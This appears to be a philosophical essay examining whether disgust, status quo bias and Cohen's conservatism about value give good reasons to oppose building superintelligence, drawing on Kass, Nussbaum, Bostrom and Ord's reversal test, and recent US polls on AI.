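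He defended the first premise with examples such as cannibalism, mutilating a corpse, and sex between a father and a consenting daughter. Hardly anyone could fully explain why these are horrible, and nobody thinks less of people who can't. Kass distrusted people who explained the horror of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding. Most people would be just as horrified if the couple were infertile.

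The second premise is harder to defend. Kass denied that cloning repels people merely because it is new, and wrote that they feel "immediately and without argument" that it violates things they rightly value. But novelty can produce the same feeling. McConnell and Kennett point out in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (2016) that Kass was also concerned with repugnance at in vitro fertilisation. Millions of families have now had children through that technique, and few people find it repulsive. Kass admitted that people calmly accept some things that once revolted them, though he thought this was not always an improvement.

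### A verdict or a piece of evidence

Kass's text supports both a strong reading, on which repugnance settles the moral question, and a weak one, on which it is some evidence and a reason to look further. He wrote that "revulsion is not an argument" and called widespread horror prima facie evidence, which stands until someone rebuts it. But he also placed the whole burden of proof on anyone who thinks the horror is only timidity or superstition, and he held that reason can never entirely grasp what the horror is about. Nobody can rebut a reason that its holder doesn't have to state, so in practice repugnance settles the question on the weak reading too.

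Kass went on to give reasons for opposing cloning. He argued that the first attempts would be dangerous experiments on children who couldn't consent. A clone might also live in the shadow of the person she was copied from, and parents who chose a child's whole genetic make-up would be manufacturing her and ruling her like despots, however kind they were. Better techniques could resolve the worry about experiments but not the one about despotism. His case against cloning rests mostly on these reasons, which people can debate without feeling any revulsion.

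McConnell and Kennett defend something close to the weak reading. They hold that an intuition has authority only if the person has trained it through long reflection. *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* concludes that repugnance can alert people to a need for caution but cannot end the debate.

### The record of disgust

The best-known objection to Kass is that disgust has often been wrong. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. Many of the earlier opponents felt disgust, as many people did at homosexuality, and were as sure as Kass that what disgusted them violated something sacred. So a person's certainty about a feeling doesn't show whether the feeling is wise.

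Kass could reply that people have also defended slavery with arguments, and nobody gives up arguing because of that. Revulsion has sometimes helped reformers too. British abolitionists printed thousands of copies of a diagram showing how tightly traders packed captives into a slave ship, and it horrified people who had never thought much about the trade. This mixed record refutes the strong reading but not the weak one.

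The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thought disgust was worse than unreliable. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she argued that it expresses a wish to avoid contamination, and ultimately to avoid reminders that we are animals who decay and die. People often project disgusting qualities onto other groups, as anti-Semites did when they described Jews as slimy or foul-smelling. She contrasted disgust with anger, which involves a claim that somebody has done harm. If a woman is angry because a factory has poisoned the river, her neighbours can test the water, but her disgust at the gay couple next door involves no claim of harm that they could check.

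Nussbaum's explanation fits superintelligence badly, because a computer doesn't sweat or rot. If anything, it applies better to people who hope to leave their bodies and live as software. Her contrast between disgust and anger is still useful, because it gives us a reason to ask anyone who recoils from a machine what harm or wrong they think somebody is doing.

Psychologists explain disgust more simply, as an evolved defence against disease. In a 2004 online study, Valerie Curtis and colleagues showed nearly 40,000 people pairs of pictures, and people rated the picture that suggested infection as more disgusting. For example, they found a towel more disgusting when its stain looked like a bodily fluid than when it was blue. Skipping a safe meal does little harm, but eating a contaminated one can kill, so a defence like this should produce many false alarms. In experiments by Paul Rozin and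 colleagues, people disliked juice that had touched a dead cockroach even though they knew the cockroach was sterile.

If moral revulsion draws on the same system that makes people avoid spoiled meat, it probably produces false alarms too. But people who recoil from superintelligence seem more likely to feel a mixture of dread, indignation and unease than a fear of infection. Explaining why people avoid spoiled meat doesn't show whether those feelings are justified.

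### Examining repugnance

Roache and Clarke, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, propose that people reflect on intuitions of repugnance rather than obey or dismiss them. They amend Kass's slogan to say there is "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance". The philosopher Peter Singer wanted to dismiss moral intuitions altogether, because they evolved among people who lived in small groups. Roache and Clarke think this goes too far, since intuitions are often quick and accurate, and people may be unable to form moral beliefs without them.

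They say an intuition may be misleading if it has obviously false implications, conflicts with the person's more basic beliefs, is hard to put into words, or concerns a situation far from everyday life. They also describe two biases. People judge an outcome to be more likely if examples come to mind easily, and if they strongly dislike it. Almost everyone has heard of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that breeds and drugs its citizens into contentment, but few people know a story in which enhanced and ordinary people live together happily. Films may influence opinions about AI in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who was most worried about job losses, including his own, but who also brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it.

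It is unfair to use one of these signs against Kass. He claims that the deepest moral knowledge is hard to put into words, so treating that difficulty as a defect assumes he is wrong. The other signs don't have this problem, and one of them clearly applies here, because superintelligence is far from everyday life.

Roache and Clarke also discuss the conservative writer Yuval Levin's objection that a taboo loses its authority once people debate it like any other proposal. This worry is reasonable for cannibalism but matters less for superintelligence, because there is no old taboo on building it for debate to weaken. Levin concludes that conservatives in a democracy have to argue their case anyway. In *Enhancing Conservatism*, Roache and Savulescu later tried to help by identifying the conservative values behind the unease, because they thought opponents too often dismissed those values.

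### Whether people object even to good consequences

Kass's argument also requires that people feel the repugnance, and that it is more than a fear of bad results. Psychologists test the second requirement by asking people whether they would still object if the results were good.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports surveys of representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed it outright. Most of these opponents would object whatever the consequences, thought the amount of use made no difference, and considered it wrong everywhere. An earlier version covered four uses and found that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded both risks and benefits. Absolute opponents are still a minority of the public for every use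 surveyed, since no more than 44% opposed any use outright.

The researchers later invited some participants back, 75 or 573 days after the surveys, for a task in which using AI would help them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used it 42% less. This suggests that people meant their earlier answers. But giving up a small personal advantage is much easier than giving up a cure for other people's cancer.

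Opponents usually gave practical reasons, even when they had just indicated that practical results wouldn't change their minds. The researchers conclude that the opposition is partly moral. Opponents may have felt an aversion first and looked for reasons afterwards. But Kass would expect the same pattern from people who knew something they couldn't express and used whatever words they had. The surveys therefore show that some opposition doesn't depend on consequences, but not whether that opposition is wise or prejudiced. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) considers whether absolute opposition is reasonable.

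*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) describes a study that instead asked people what would change their decision about whether someone should develop a particular AI system. Hardly anyone said that nothing would. Concerns about how well the system worked came up in 53.3% of cases, and concerns about its effects on society in 42.3%. One participant would reject an AI lawyer if it put too many human lawyers out of work. The question prompts people to name a condition, so it probably makes them sound more flexible than they are. Asking whether they would object regardless of the benefits may make them sound more rigid.

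Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults to rate samples from a list of 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants first considered AI as it was in 2025, then imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations that the public was willing to automate rose from 30% to 58%.

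Another 12% of occupations remained off limits on moral grounds. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the study, lists scores on a scale of moral repugnance from 1 to 7:

| Occupation | Repugnance at using AI |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Administrative judges and hearing officers | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
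| File clerks | 2.17 |

Answers on such a scale may not reflect deep moral wisdom. In the case of athletes, anyone can see that having a machine run 100 metres in four seconds would miss the point of the race. Respondents also had to assume only that the work would be better and cheaper, not that everyone would be better off. So a father could accept that a machine would keep his daughter safer than any nursery teacher would and still expect her to lose something by it.

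Some people who want a human involved may not be objecting to AI on principle. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people whose information they would prefer to rely on if AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. AI and a human together was the choice of 81%, while 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. Wanting both is sensible if humans and AI make different mistakes.

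### Public opinion on superintelligence

Most polls about advanced AI cover its pace or safety. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the "too fast" share at 63% in February. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?*, summarized its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

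The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked more directly about superhuman AI. Its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds thought advanced AI would probably significantly harm humanity without proper safeguards.

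These answers mostly express precaution. Someone who wants a pause until safety is proven may also object to superintelligence that is proven safe, but the question would not detect that. An older poll may show support for forgoing superintelligence or only for delaying it, which is a much weaker aim. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence and 16% disagreed, but it also describes the question as being about delay.

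Kass could cite polls showing overwhelming opposition to human cloning itself. Superintelligence worries many people, but these polls about it don't show widespread repugnance at a version that works as promised. His argument from repugnance therefore has less support when applied to superintelligence than it had against cloning in 1997.

### What people may recoil from

People who do find superintelligence repugnant may be reacting to quite different things, and some of those reactions are better founded than others.

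One is a counterfeit person. A widow might turn to a machine for comfort and then feel sick when she remembers that it has never lost anyone. Her reaction is easy to explain, because she wanted sympathy and got an imitation of it. This could also explain the high scores for clergy and therapists. But people judge whether someone has a mind by faces, voices and fluent speech, which were good guides when only humans could talk. They may now feel sympathy for a program that has no feelings, or revulsion at a machine that does have them. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites research in which people who had bonded with AI systems were distressed when someone harmed them. A superintelligence also doesn't have to imitate anybody to design vaccines, so this reaction supports rules against deception more than a ban.

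Other people recoil from a mind made to serve. Kass's complaint about despotism applies here, because engineers would choose the machine's desires as well as its abilities. If the machine has experiences, there is a serious reason for the reaction, because its makers would be using someone for their own purposes. It is unclear whether it would matter that the machine was happy to serve. We suspect that a contented human slave has had his spirit broken, but a machine built to enjoy its work would have had no earlier spirit to break, so the human case is a poor guide. The reaction is a good reason not to build minds that might be conscious until people understand them much better, but it doesn't count against a superintelligence that certainly feels nothing, because nobody would be in servitude.

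The reaction against rule by a machine is easier to defend. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 36% answered "not at all" and 5% "a great deal". According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian than humans (more willing to sacrifice one person to help several) and trust such advisers less as a result. These are doubts about how well machines would decide, and good evidence could remove them.

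*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, tried to measure opposition that would persist despite good evidence. Its questions included whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The study separates this objection from concerns about civilian deaths or battlefield success, but is less suited to showing who would change their minds if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians.

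The principled reason against machine rule, suggested by Jonas's work, is that people ought to govern themselves and answer for what they decide. That would hold even if the machine governed well. Experience with human rulers adds a different reason, since kings who answered to nobody often enriched their families and jailed their critics. This lesson may not carry over to a machine, which might have no family to enrich but might also have faults that no king had and that its subjects would be slow to notice.

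Finally, people may recoil from the replacement of humanity. If machines killed everyone, the reason for the repugnance would be obvious. A peaceful replacement is harder to judge, because Kass himself thought that having children means accepting one's own "replacement", and he admired parents for it, so being succeeded can't be what is repugnant. Some people have felt a similar horror at the thought of immigrants outnumbering their own ethnic group, and that horror is no evidence that anything of value would be lost.

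Anyone who trusts the reaction to machines therefore has to point to a relevant difference. The best candidate is that the machines might feel nothing, which would leave nobody to enjoy anything. That is an excellent reason, but people can't judge from their horror whether it applies, because they have no experience of minds that are much cleverer than they are and may or may not be conscious. If the successors were conscious and happy, the horror would have to rest on attachment to humanity itself. That attachment needn't be irrational, since a mother doesn't have to think her son better than other boys to want him to live. But someone who feels it can't easily tell it apart from a dislike of strangers or of change.

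## Status quo bias and the reversal test

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for a state of affairs because it is the present one. People can rarely tell whether this bias is their only reason for opposing a change, but researchers can sometimes find out by giving similar people different starting points and comparing their choices. If the bias explains much of the opposition to superintelligence, the opponents' belief that the world would be better off without such machines deserves less trust.

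### Mugs and chocolate bars

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave each student in one class a coffee mug, asked the class to fill in a questionnaire, and then offered the students a large Swiss chocolate bar in exchange for the mug. Another class received the chocolate first and could exchange it for a mug, and a third group chose between the two.

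| What students had at first | Number of students | Preferred the mug | Preferred the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

The groups were comparable, and anyone who wanted to trade only had to hold up a piece of paper. In another of Knetsch's experiments, students valued chocolate bars at about $1.83 on average if they already owned them, and at about $0.90 if they would have had to give up money for them.

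The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, accept that this may not be irrational, because the students may have grown fond of their mugs. They find a survey of Californian electricity customers more convincing, since fondness is unlikely to explain a preference for unreliable power. Of the customers with reliable power, 60.2% preferred the service they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers received. Of those with unreliable power, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% wanted the better service at a higher price.

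Samuelson and Zeckhauser's *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988) found a substantial bias in academics' choices of health plans and pensions. It also reported experiments with imaginary decisions. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of these and again found strong evidence of the bias in three. Economists still disagree about what causes the mug effect, which disappears under some changes to the procedure.

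Part of the explanation may be that people care more about losses than about gains of the same size. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When another group saw the same options described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 78% chose the gamble. People are used to deaths from cancer and old age, so they may think of a cure developed by superintelligence as a gain and give it less weight than the loss of something they have, such as control over their own affairs.

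### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord consider a safe, affordable way to make everyone more intelligent. Some critics expect the results to be bad overall, perhaps because cleverer people would get bored sooner or invent deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to make everyone less intelligent. Hardly any would say yes, and those who say no have to maintain that any small change from the present level, up or down, would make things worse.

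The present level of a quantity is very unlikely to be the best one, just as a walker set down at random in hilly country is very unlikely to land on a summit. A change in one direction or the other would usually be an improvement. Bostrom and Ord therefore propose that anyone who thinks it bad to change a quantity in one direction should consider changing it in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level is best, and if they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

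At most, the reversal test shifts the burden of argument, because a person who can't explain why the present level is best may still be right. A cook may not know why her grandmother's recipe uses one spoonful of salt, but that doesn't mean the dish would be better with two. Some philosophers also think it can be rational to prefer a thing because it already exists. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that critics can meet the burden in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believed.

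The President's Council on Bioethics, under Kass, nearly applied the reversal test to its own position. Its report on enhancement asked whether people had already lengthened life too much and ought to undo some of the increase. The council then said that it wouldn't favour shortening lives, but that it didn't consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord object that it then dropped the subject. If both a shorter and a longer maximum lifespan would be worse than the present one, the council should have explained why.

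The test is less of a problem for people who make the value claim, since they need not say that more intelligence would do harm. Bostrom and Ord think there might be no benefit in making everyone four inches taller, so the cost of altering clothes and buildings could be reason enough to leave height alone. Someone might similarly think that intelligence beyond a certain level adds nothing to human life, but they would still have to explain why people have already reached that level. The test does not apply to the duty claim, because Bostrom and Ord consider only consequences and leave open whether some acts are wrong regardless of their results.

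### Four ways to defend the present level

Bostrom and Ord discuss four explanations a defender of the present level could give. They accept that such explanations sometimes succeed, but they do not accept them for human intelligence.

One reason to prefer the current level of a trait is evolutionary adaptation. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because natural selection would have removed much larger or smaller ones. This argument is weaker for human intelligence. Large brains use a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous, but food is now plentiful in much of the world and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution also favours having descendants, which is not the same as living well. The argument doesn't apply to AI, whose current capability is just the highest that companies have reached so far. An opponent of superintelligence could say that human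 emotions and institutions developed in a world where nothing was cleverer than people. That is true, but they also developed in a world without cities, so the novelty of superintelligence alone doesn't show that it would be bad for people.

Transition costs can also justify keeping the status quo. An American might think the metric system is better but still oppose switching because of the expense. Bostrom and Ord reply that the costs of adapting to greater intelligence, such as rewriting school curricula, would occur once, whereas the benefits would be permanent. The same reply applies to retraining workers displaced by AI, but not to losing control of machines, because that loss could also be permanent.

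On risk, they argue that uncertainty includes unexpectedly good results, and that more intelligence could help people survive dangers such as pandemics. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen benefits such as literature or music. But in this example the australopithecines themselves become more intelligent. Opponents of superintelligence fear something closer to a different species becoming more intelligent and taking over the tribe's land, in which case that species' music would have done little to make up for the tribe's loss.

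The last explanation is that, on a person-affecting view, nobody has to create cleverer people just because their lives would be better. Bostrom and Ord reply that making oneself less intelligent by eating lead paint would be foolish, so becoming slightly more intelligent should be good for a person. They admit that a huge increase might turn her into someone else, though children change enormously as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them. This difficulty matters less for superintelligence than for human enhancement, because building a separate machine need not change anyone's identity.

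### Whether AI should return to the level of 2020

For superintelligence, the quantity to test is the capability of the most capable AI. An opponent who thinks it would be bad to raise this capability much further should say whether it would be good to lower it, for instance to its 2020 level. The best language models of that year wrote fluent paragraphs, but few people trusted them with much else. Asking whether human intelligence should be lower is a fair reversal only for someone who objects to more intelligence of any kind, because a person could welcome cleverer people and still object to machines that are cleverer than all of them.

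Suppose an opponent of superintelligence answers the reversal test by saying that AI should return to its 2020 level. This is the clearest way to avoid the charge of status quo bias, because she isn't defending the present level. Bostrom and Ord think Sandel may pass their test for the same reason, since he seems to want parents to influence their children's traits less than they already do. The Amish also accept a lower level of technology than their neighbours.

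Many Americans might sympathize somewhat with this answer. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll in which 57% of voters said that the costs of AI outweigh its benefits and 34% said the opposite. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. But people can think AI does more harm than good without wanting to go back, just as someone can think cars have ruined her city and still drive to work. An opponent who would go back to 2020 also has to explain why she would stop there. If her reason is that she was used to the world of 2020, she is biased towards an earlier status quo.

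She might instead say that today's AI is useful, so lowering its capability would be bad, but that raising it too far would cross a threshold beyond which humans are no longer in charge. This involves no strange coincidence. An oven bakes bread well at 180 degrees but would ruin it at 20 or 400. Superintelligence would also be a very large change, and Bostrom and Ord concede in a note that their test is less decisive for such changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to include a best one.

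But the threshold answer doesn't show that today's level is best. If AI becomes more useful up to the threshold where people lose control, the best level is just below it, which may be well above the present one. Someone who opposes every further step would also have to argue that nobody knows where the threshold is and any step might cross it, which is an argument from risk.

The threshold answer is also suspicious if the threshold always turns out to be slightly above whatever AI can already do. Someone who gives this answer can avoid the suspicion by saying in advance where the threshold is. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, by the blogger natezsharpe, proposes keeping "tool AI" but not building a superintelligence that works in every domain. The system to avoid would match the smartest humans in nearly every field, act on its own for more than a month, run at least five times as fast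 as people, cost less than human labour and be easy to copy.

That definition is about ability, but being in charge depends on authority. A city council could let a simple program make its decisions without checking them, while a brilliant system might only give advice. Many people care about this difference. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, but people are much less comfortable with AI making decisions about them. If people could keep authority over a superintelligence, building it would not cross the threshold, and the threshold answer would support laws about who decides. The answer counts against building it only if a machine that much cleverer than everyone would eventually take charge.

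Her other defence of the present level of AI is that building superintelligence would be irreversible. If governments rolled AI back and regretted it, engineers could rebuild it from the published research, but people might never be able to remove a superintelligence that ran the world. This difference is real, but irreversibility is a drawback only if the change might turn out badly. People wanted the eradication of smallpox to be irreversible, for example. She therefore has to show a serious chance of disaster, which turns her defence into a precautionary claim.

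The threshold is the stronger of these two defences if she can say roughly where it lies and why a more capable machine would cross it. It gives her a reason to object even to a change that people could later undo.

### A double reversal for AI

People can answer the simple test by pointing to risks or transition costs, so Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test. In their example, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before the accident. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this.

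If so, Bostrom and Ord argue, it would also be good to use the therapy in a world where nobody had ever contaminated the water, because people would end up equally intelligent in both cases. Their argument is clever because it automatically accounts for risks and transition costs. Anyone who worried about living among more intelligent people would have the same worry when the chemical disappeared, so if she still wouldn't poison the water, that worry can't have been decisive.

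In a similar story about AI, a fault spreads through the world's chip factories. Each year's computers are slower than the last, so AI systems get worse, and the hospitals that rely on them struggle. Engineers then find a training method that exactly offsets the loss. An opponent of superintelligence who doesn't want to roll AI back should welcome the method. Years later the factories recover, and the new method combined with fast chips would make AI more capable than it is today. Should anyone damage the chips to keep AI at its old level?

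An opponent of superintelligence can suggest a legal limit on computing power, which injures nobody, instead of destroying chips, which sounds foolish. In the original example, people could stay at the old level of intelligence only through something like poison or brain surgery. Part of the horror may come from the thought of doing such things to people, whatever level of intelligence results.

The two stories also differ in who benefits. People regain their own abilities when the chemical disappears, but when the factories recover, machines become more capable and people stay as they were. If people had relied on AI to run the power stations while poisoned water made them ill, some might want the work back once they recovered.

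A further difficulty is that a single recovery might make AI only slightly more capable. Bostrom and Ord address this by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by therapy and recovery, that leaves people far more intelligent. They ask at what point anyone should have refused. It is hard to name one for human intelligence, but an opponent of superintelligence would refuse before the round that left people unable to overrule the machines. She may not know which round that is, but her uncertainty is a reason to stop early, not evidence that there is no such round. The double reversal therefore makes a fairly good case for modest improvements in AI and a weak one for superintelligence.

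### When the status quo is itself a change

Bostrom and Ord note that "status quo" can mean either the present value of a quantity or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. For human intelligence these are nearly the same, because it changes slowly, but for AI they are very different, because companies will go on making it more capable if nobody intervenes. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports that 58% of 1,741 voters surveyed said AI had made their lives noticeably different from a few years before. A slight majority in a Quinnipiac University poll said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

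Status quo bias may therefore favour building superintelligence. A legislator who does nothing allows development to continue, and she may prefer this partly because it doesn't require her to decide anything. Bostrom and Ord mention a related tendency, omission bias, in which people prefer a harmful result of inaction to a less harmful result of action. For an engineer, though, inaction means not building, so omission bias could make him more reluctant to continue.

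The test also applies to the speed of progress. Someone who thinks slowing AI down would be bad should say whether speeding it up would be good. If they think neither would be good, they have to explain why the present pace is best, even though it depends on investors' moods, competition between companies and the supply of chips. This is a fair challenge to the minority of Americans who tell pollsters that the pace is about right, but not to the majority who think it is too fast.

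A ban would become the new status quo. After twenty years, people would be used to it, and legislators might keep it out of habit even if engineers had solved the problems that led to it. A pause with no review date could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Legislators could guard against this by making the law expire unless they voted to renew it.

### Whether more intelligence is better

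Both reversal tests are persuasive largely because hardly anyone wants to be less intelligent. People naturally infer from this that intelligence is very valuable. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that its value for survival is unproven. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food or to shelter in burrows or water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards.

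Humans, by contrast, have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Klotz thinks this danger follows from human understanding, which produces weapons as well as cures. He concludes that even an AI with well-chosen goals would carry the same danger, since its power to change the world could exceed its ability to predict the results. He wants the builders of general intelligence to bear the burden of showing that they can manage the risks, but he does not call for a ban.

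Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, whereas *Homo sapiens* is only one. Klotz also admits that we notice the simple creatures that lasted and forget the many that died out. Simple organisms can also disrupt a planet. Cyanobacteria, another of his examples of persistence, filled the atmosphere with oxygen, and some scientists think this killed many other microbes and helped to freeze the Earth.

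He also cites a study that found that mammals with larger brains are more likely to be endangered, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. That explanation doesn't apply to software, which has no pregnancies or litters. And since people cause most of the threats that wild mammals now face, the finding may partly reflect the danger of living beside a much cleverer species. That would be a reason to fear a superintelligence's power, but it wouldn't show that intelligence is bad for those who have it.

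Klotz thinks the strongest objection is that only an intelligent species could prevent its own extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid. He replies that no species has yet done so, and that humans have created new dangers faster than they have learned to control them. This is a reasonable warning, though the evidence for it comes from one species and mostly from the last hundred years.

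Klotz also grants that survival isn't the only thing that matters. Understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be worth having even if they make a species less likely to last, and few people would swap a million years of human life for 450 million years as a horseshoe crab. This concession limits how far his argument supports the value claim. He still insists that the practical case for advanced AI, that it will solve urgent problems, is about survival. Some of it is, but a cure for arthritis would be a benefit even if it didn't affect how long the species lasted.

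Klotz's argument suggests another answer to the reversal test. Someone who accepted it could say that humanity would have been safer if it had never become so intelligent, so she would not have to call the present level ideal. She could still oppose lowering intelligence now, because nuclear weapons would remain and the people in charge of them would be less able to prevent an accident.

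## Conservatism about existing value

The reversal test asks people who oppose a change to explain why the present level of something is best. They could answer with conservatism about value, a view defended by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, which holds that people have a reason to keep existing valuable things even when somewhat better replacements are available. Cohen was a Marxist with no attachment to conservative politics, and he did not base his view on religion or a natural order. His reason doesn't depend on danger, so it would still apply if superintelligence were guaranteed to be safe. His is the most developed secular theory of value that critics of superintelligence might adopt.

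### Valuing a thing and valuing what it carries

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, thinks people should value a good thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value it carries. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with a hypothetical example. Suppose Michelangelo had carved his David from a unique material, and could destroy the statue and use the material for a statue of Eve that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. Anyone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would tell him to do it, but on Cohen's view that would be a failure to value David as the particular statue it is.

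Personal valuing is different, because it depends on a relationship. A woman may keep a plain wedding dress because she was married in it, even when she could afford a finer one, but a stranger has no such reason to keep it.

Cohen also thought that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything. He imagined a man surveying the parts of himself that are still flesh, including parts of his brain, and replacing each defective bit with a perfect artificial substitute, which Cohen called "a ghastly scenario". This idea is close to Sandel's giftedness, and neither makes clear which given things people should leave alone. The other two ideas in Cohen's theory are more original.

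Cohen applied those two ideas to humanity as well. Even if genetic changes could eliminate traits such as envy, he would not want to remove all our bad traits, partly because they belong to a package he cherished as a whole. Human beings have a certain kind of value, and they are also us. Pugh and colleagues point out that Cohen's view avoids a problem facing most defenders of human nature, who have to explain why blind evolution should have produced something specially valuable. Had humans evolved differently, Cohen would have wanted to preserve that other nature.

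But perhaps David is irreplaceable because of its history, not merely because it exists. Pugh and colleagues change the example so that Michelangelo carves Eve without harming David, then immediately thinks of a better statue that he could make only by destroying Eve. The case for letting him seems much stronger, because Eve has no history. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly argues that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, relies instead on the pain of losing what one is attached to. A reason based on attachment to keep life as it was before superintelligence would fade sooner than one based on history, because children would grow up who had never known that life.

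### When preferring the status quo is rational

Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that some preference for the status quo is rational if Cohen's principle is true, but does not try to prove the principle. If people have reason to preserve a valuable thing, they plausibly have reason to prefer outcomes in which it survives. They have this reason only because the thing exists, so a person who responds to it will favour whatever valuable things already exist, and would have favoured others had those existed instead. Knetsch's students showed the same pattern with their mugs and chocolate, but if Cohen's principle is true, the preference for existing valuable things responds to a real reason.

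Nebel gives the example of the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals. Job still has reason to wish he had kept his first family, and nobody would call that wish a bias.

The argument doesn't justify every attachment to the present. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British drivers to the right-hand side of the road without accidents or expense. Many people would see no reason to refuse. Cohen's principle is consistent with this judgement, because driving on the left has no value of its own to preserve.

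Cohen thought the reversal test didn't apply to his view, since Bostrom and Ord discuss only consequences. Nebel disagrees, because a world in which people preserve what they should may be better for that reason. But he thinks an opponent of cognitive enhancement can use Cohen's principle to answer the test in part, by saying that making people either cleverer or less clever would damage existing ways of life. The answer is only partial because the benefits of the change might still outweigh the damage. Nebel also warns that people may use the principle to excuse too much, especially where the status quo includes injustice.

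The answer works less directly for AI, because the present capability of AI systems is very recent and few people cherish it. An opponent of superintelligence could cherish the human life around those systems, such as courts in which people judge one another, but she would have to show that more capable machines would destroy it.

### How much better a replacement must be

In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) expresses the view as a formula. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ the weight of the extra reason to keep what exists. People should accept the replacement only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ.

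Suppose the existing thing is worth 100 and the extra reason to keep it counts for 30. A replacement must then be worth more than 130, so people should accept one worth 150 but refuse one worth 120, even though it would be better by 20. Cohen admitted that conservatism is "an expensive taste", and with these figures it can mean forgoing up to 30 in value.

Cohen never said how large the extra reason is. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen told readers not to expect him to weigh this reason against other considerations. Cohen did say that it isn't absolute and that justice always outweighs it.

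Any finite weight leads to the same difficulty. Suppose that human civilisation is worth 100 and that superintelligence would replace it with something worth 1,000. The gain of 900 is thirty times the weight of the reason to refuse. Raising that weight to 500, five times the value of civilisation, would still justify any replacement worth more than 600. Bostrom's estimates of the good at stake exceed any threshold that Cohen could plausibly have set. Cohen's view therefore supports only the limited claim that a future without superintelligence is no worse than one that superintelligence would make slightly better.

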